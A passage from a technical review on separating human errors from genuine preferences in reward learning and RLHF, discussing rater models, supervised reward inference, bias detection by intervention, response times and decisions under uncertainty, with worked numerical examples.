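Even if nobody makes systematic errors, differences between raters can lead the Bradley–Terry model to give a higher score to the response that is worse for them overall. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer response A by one point, 30 per cent prefer B by four points, and all have β = 1. A wins 52 per cent of the votes, so the model scores it slightly higher, although B is better by half a point on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that this cannot be detected from win rates alone, because a population in which everyone slightly prefers A would vote the same way. They cite results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater, under certain conditions on how preferences are structured.

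### Tests of rater models against Bradley–Terry

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a structured rater model with standard training on real language models. The rater model assigns each rater a reliability, the probability that the rater's label matches the true preference. Training alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and using those estimates to update the language model and the reliabilities.

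Suppose a rater is 80 per cent reliable and picks a response that the current model thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being better. The probability that the label is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

Training therefore mostly pushes the language model away from the rater's choice. This helps if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the method treats the label that could have corrected it as an error. Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reliabilities. Their proof assumes that the model's preference probabilities already match the truth, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

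In experiments, the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points over four standard training methods. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's responses, so it doesn't independently measure correctness. If the judge shares the raters' bias toward long or confident responses, a model can raise its win rate by catering to that bias.

*ResponseRank* (2025) provides a somewhat more independent comparison, on a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses. The method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be and trains the reward model to preserve that ranking. With agreement between the four raters as the measure of strength, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a designated better answer, rose by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The gain depended on a fairly clean measure of strength.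 Raters who share a bias will also agree, so agreement does not prove that a preference is strong.

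## Information that separates errors from preferences

Fein and colleagues could tell a length bias from a real preference for detail because they already knew which answers were correct. Choices alone don't provide that kind of information, but researchers can get it by setting tasks whose rewards they know, changing a person's situation, timing her choices, or watching her decide under uncertainty. Each approach depends on its own assumption, and adding a bias term is safe only to the extent that this assumption holds.

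### Learning the reward directly

Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to train a planner as a model of the human. Schwarzer and colleagues also use such tasks, but without building a human model. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

For each training task, one part of the network turns several recordings of behaviour into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another part takes this list and a state of the environment, and predicts the reward in that state. Training minimises the average of

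(predicted reward − true reward)²

The labelled states need not be ones the person visited, so researchers can choose states that an assistant is likely to reach later.

As training tasks accumulate, the prediction converges to the average true reward across all tasks that would have produced the same behaviour. An assistant that plans with this average achieves the highest expected reward the evidence allows. The proof requires a network flexible enough to represent the average, training that finds the best fit, and labelled states from everywhere in the environment. Convergence does not make rewards identifiable. Suppose half the men who pick dessert 73 per cent of the time value it one point more than fruit, while the other half value it one point less but feel tempted. The network then predicts a preference of zero for all of them, because the two values cancel out in the average.

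Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of its goal and never headed for the goal. A score of 1 means the arm or object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it got no closer on average.

| Training data | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
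| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| None (program given the true reward) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored below zero on both tasks. The new method also learned to place objects from gestures that only pointed towards the goal, scoring 0.82. On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, it recovered nearly all the attainable reward for all 12 kinds of simulated person, and did at least as well as their known-reward method for each.

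Some failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The network could predict high rewards in places where it had no data, and the program that planned with those rewards then went there. Predicting only the goal's position needed less data, and 80 tasks were enough for scores of 0.93 and 0.76. That version had an advantage in the comparison because it used ready-made controllers to reach the goal, but the result fits the expectation that correct structure helps most when data are scarce.

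### Whether people err alike elsewhere

All of these demonstrators were simulated, and they behaved the same way in training and in use. A network trained on arms that circle the mirror image of the goal would send the robot to the wrong side if someone demonstrated the task normally. People may also err differently when an experimenter pays them for points than when they pursue their own goals.

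For a single bias, a correction measured in an experiment helps only if the bias there is similar enough to the bias in the real choice. The man choosing between dessert and fruit had a preference and a temptation that added up to 1. Suppose researchers pay him to pick whichever dish carries the higher number, and measure how much a dessert sways him. If they estimate his preference by subtracting this measured temptation from 1, their error is the difference between the measured temptation and his temptation at lunch. If they subtract nothing, their error is all of his temptation at lunch. The correction therefore helps if the measured temptation is above zero and less than twice his temptation at lunch. If he feels a temptation of 1 in the experiment but only 0.3 at lunch, the correction increases the error from 0.3 to 0.7.

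Supervised reward inference also depends on how common each preference is in the training data, because the network learns this along with how people err. Suppose researchers tell half their volunteers to get soup and half to get a sandwich, and a fifth of each group picks up the wrong one. Among those holding a sandwich, 20 per cent wanted soup. In a canteen where 90 per cent of customers want soup and people make the same mistakes at the same rate, 69 per cent of those holding a sandwich wanted soup. A network trained on the volunteers would still estimate 20 per cent. An observer with an explicit human model could keep the error rates and replace the prior over preferences.

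Researchers may be able to separate errors from preferences without knowing the whole reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work that used the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate drivers' skill. Such facts hold outside the laboratory, so researchers can use them to measure errors in the setting they want to study.

### Changing the user's situation

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system can tell that a user is biased. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with a fixed but unknown probability. For each option, she keeps a probability distribution over how good it is. She draws one random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The AI system sees her choices but not the outcomes.

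Suppose she perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option truly succeeds with probability μ, she perceives successes at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

The main theorem on passive observation states that her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates ν. The proof goes round by round:

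1. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each option.
2. Whichever option they pick, both have the same chance of recording a success.
3. Their updated beliefs therefore have the same probabilities, and so do their next choices.

For example, if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, options that succeed 70 and 40 per cent of the time seem to her to succeed 45 and 60 per cent of the time. She settles on the worse option, and an observer who assumes she is unbiased concludes that it is the better one. When u is greater than v, she ranks the options correctly, so the observer can still work out which is best without detecting the bias.

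In simulations of up to 800 rounds, no classifier that saw only the choices did better than chance. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart.

An observer without that information can sometimes get it by intervening. Biechy and colleagues prove this for a form of confirmation bias in which the user becomes more likely to mistake a failure for a success as she grows more confident in the option. The observer makes her favourite option fail many times in a row. Suppose she starts out expecting it to succeed 83 per cent of the time, with the confidence of someone who has seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a 23 per cent success rate and will usually switch to another option, while a user who mistook every failure for a success expects 95 per cent and stays. By their theorem, a long enough run of failures distinguishes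 biased from unbiased users with any required reliability, provided that the biased user starts out confident enough that she will probably never notice a failure.

In the main simulation, 16 forced rounds were enough to classify users with 95 per cent accuracy, fewer than the guaranteed limit of 260. When users were free to leave the failing option, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about ten failures.

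These results come from a user with an extreme bias, who initially notices about one failure in 3,600 under the published settings. The test still worked when she noticed one in 12, but when she noticed one in nine, the version that let users leave failed to reach the target within 600 rounds. No humans took part. When a small language model played the user, it reported success after at most 35 per cent of failures, at about the same level of confidence, and the test might not detect a bias that weak.

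The test also cannot detect some other biases. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forcing failures will not expose this bias, because she records them as an unbiased user would. A user who keeps choosing a failing option may also do so because she likes it. An observer who had ruled that out in advance would mistake her liking for confirmation bias, which is another case of absorption.

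Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures too disruptive for real use, and argue that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Milder changes can also be informative. The canteen customer took soup on 25 days out of 100 when the sandwiches were by the till. If the canteen swaps the two and she then takes soup on 95 days out of 100, the log-odds of soup rise from −1.10 to 2.94. If being by the till boosts either food equally, her preference for soup is the average of the two values, 0.92, and the till's effect is half the difference, 2.02. But if the till affects only the sandwiches, because she has to queue for soup anyway, her real preference is 2.94. The swap shows that position affects her choices, but estimating her preference still requires an assumption about how.

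### How quickly people choose

Response times can replace an assumption about random error. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact that an observer cannot infer average utility from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise. In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 5 per cent chance of $20, and her attitude to risk varies from moment to moment. She takes the certain dollar 60 per cent of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because she strongly prefers it the rest of the time. An observer who assumes symmetrical noise, as the Boltzmann-rational model does for two options, would wrongly infer that the certain dollar has the higher average utility.

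Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume instead that people choose faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger. There is plenty of evidence for this pattern, both in judgements of brightness or loudness and in choices based on taste. Their rule is that someone prefers soup on average if, for every time limit, she chooses soup within the limit at least as often as she chooses a sandwich within it. Suppose she takes soup at 60 lunches out of 100:

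| Time limit | Soup | Sandwiches, if she hesitates over them | Sandwiches, if she grabs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 seconds | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If she chooses sandwiches slowly, soup leads at every time limit, so she prefers soup. If she chooses them quickly, sandwiches lead at one second and the rule doesn't determine which she prefers, since a few very strong urges for a sandwich might outweigh many mild ones for soup.

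The rule works because a choice within a given time means that the utility gap exceeded a certain size. If, for every size, gaps larger than that favour soup at least as often as they favour sandwiches, the average gap must favour soup. The observer doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to which gap. Random variation in speed usually does no harm if it is unrelated to the choice. When the noise is symmetrical, the rule gives the same ranking as choice frequencies, so the observer loses nothing by using it.

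The rule fails when a bias makes choices fast. If the customer grabs the sandwiches by the till without thinking, she will have chosen them more often than the alternative by every time limit, and the observer will conclude that she prefers them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the usual pattern, in which mistakes are slower than correct answers. Response times help with lopsided random error, but they can make an observer more confident that an impulsive bias is a preference. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to surveys with a method that also estimates response biases, so that researchers can adjust for them.

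### Decisions under uncertainty

A decision with an obvious answer reveals little about what someone values, because almost everyone would choose the same way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The doctor does best by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats everyone above 20 per cent and no one below, c is 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

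The observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, from

log(2/δ) / (density of cases near c × ε)

decisions. For an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 74 decisions if patients' probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 738 if a tenth as many fall near her threshold. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

Laidlaw and Russell extend this to a doctor who errs systematically because she uses only some of the available information, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information she uses, the same calculation works with the probability of a heart attack given that information alone. The observer needs a specific assumption about the structure of her errors in this case, because assuming only that she is close to optimal would not identify c, even with unlimited data.

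That structure has to be right. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack based on blood pressure and heart rate, but only 5 per cent when the heart tracing is also considered. A doctor ignores the tracing and treats him, which shows that her c is at most 0.3. An observer who thinks she read the tracing concludes that her c is at most 0.05, and so that she considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

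When the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the doctor's decisions can still identify c, but estimating it precisely takes far more decisions. The proof also has to rule out coincidences in which a doctor relying on different information would make the same decisions at this particular threshold. In every version, the observer has to know the true probabilities, and the doctor has to weigh them correctly. With the distortion that Kwon and colleagues used, a 5 per cent risk feels like 13 per cent. A doctor whose c is 0.13 would then start treating at 5 per cent, and the observer would again overstate how much worse the doctor considers a missed heart attack.

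### Testing one bias term

None of these studies tests a complete procedure for deciding whether to include a bias term, but they support parts of one:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fit the term on known-reward tasks, including some where the bias cannot operate | Supported for fitting on known rewards, mainly by simulations (Reddy, Shah, Ghosal and their colleagues). Including tasks without the bias is an inference |
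| 2. Predict choices in a changed setting without refitting | Inference. Biechy and colleagues show that a change can expose a bias, but not that passing such a test makes inferred rewards more accurate |
| 3. Compare the rewards inferred with and without the term, using held-back known-reward tasks to score them | Supported as a test. Milli and Dragan did this with real people, and the added structure did not help |
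| 4. If the answers disagree about the behaviour of interest, keep both | Inference |

Suppose an assistant wants to know how much the pupil who finds revising boring values passing a test. The test is now ten days away, and passing still depends on one evening's revision. The log-odds that he revises are again 1 with a test ahead and −0.8 without one, so with β = 1 the prospect of passing is worth 1.8 to him that evening. If he is short-sighted, passing will be worth more than that to him on the day of the test.

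For step 1, he plays a week-long game in which he earns points on different days but receives the prize for all of them at the end. A point earned later is worth as much as one earned today, so neglecting later points is an error. When both options give points on the same day, he chooses two points over one 73 per cent of the time, which confirms that β is 1. But he chooses ten points three days from now over five today only 53 per cent of the time. A model without short-sightedness could match the 53 per cent by lowering β to 0.024, but it would then predict an almost random choice between two points and one on the same day.

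Two forms of short-sightedness fit equally well, a constant discount factor and hyperbolic discounting. Step 2 separates them with a longer delay:

| Human model | Takes 10 points in 3 days over 5 today | Takes 8 points in 6 days over 2 today | Inferred value of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias term | 99% | Over 99% | 1.8 |
| Constant discount factor of 0.8 | 53% | 52% | 16.8 |
| Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.318 | 53% | 68% | 7.5 |

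If he takes the eight points 68 per cent of the time, the result matches the prediction of the hyperbolic version but not the constant one. Without this step, the assistant might have used a term that fits the first task perfectly but more than doubles the inferred value of passing.

For step 3, the researchers hide the point values in some of the games and have each model infer them from his choices. If the hyperbolic model is more accurate, that is a good reason to use it for similar games, but the game lasted only a week and the test is ten days away. The game also had a set goal, to earn as many points as possible, so neglecting later points was a mistake. Outside the game, he may fully understand his options and care less about a result ten days away, which would not be a mistake by Bernheim's definition.

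The assistant should therefore treat both 1.8 and 7.5 as possible values of passing the test. It can remind him about the test, because a reminder barely inconveniences him and makes sense at either value. It should ask him before cancelling an outing worth 4 to him so that he can revise, because cancelling is worthwhile only if passing is worth 7.5.
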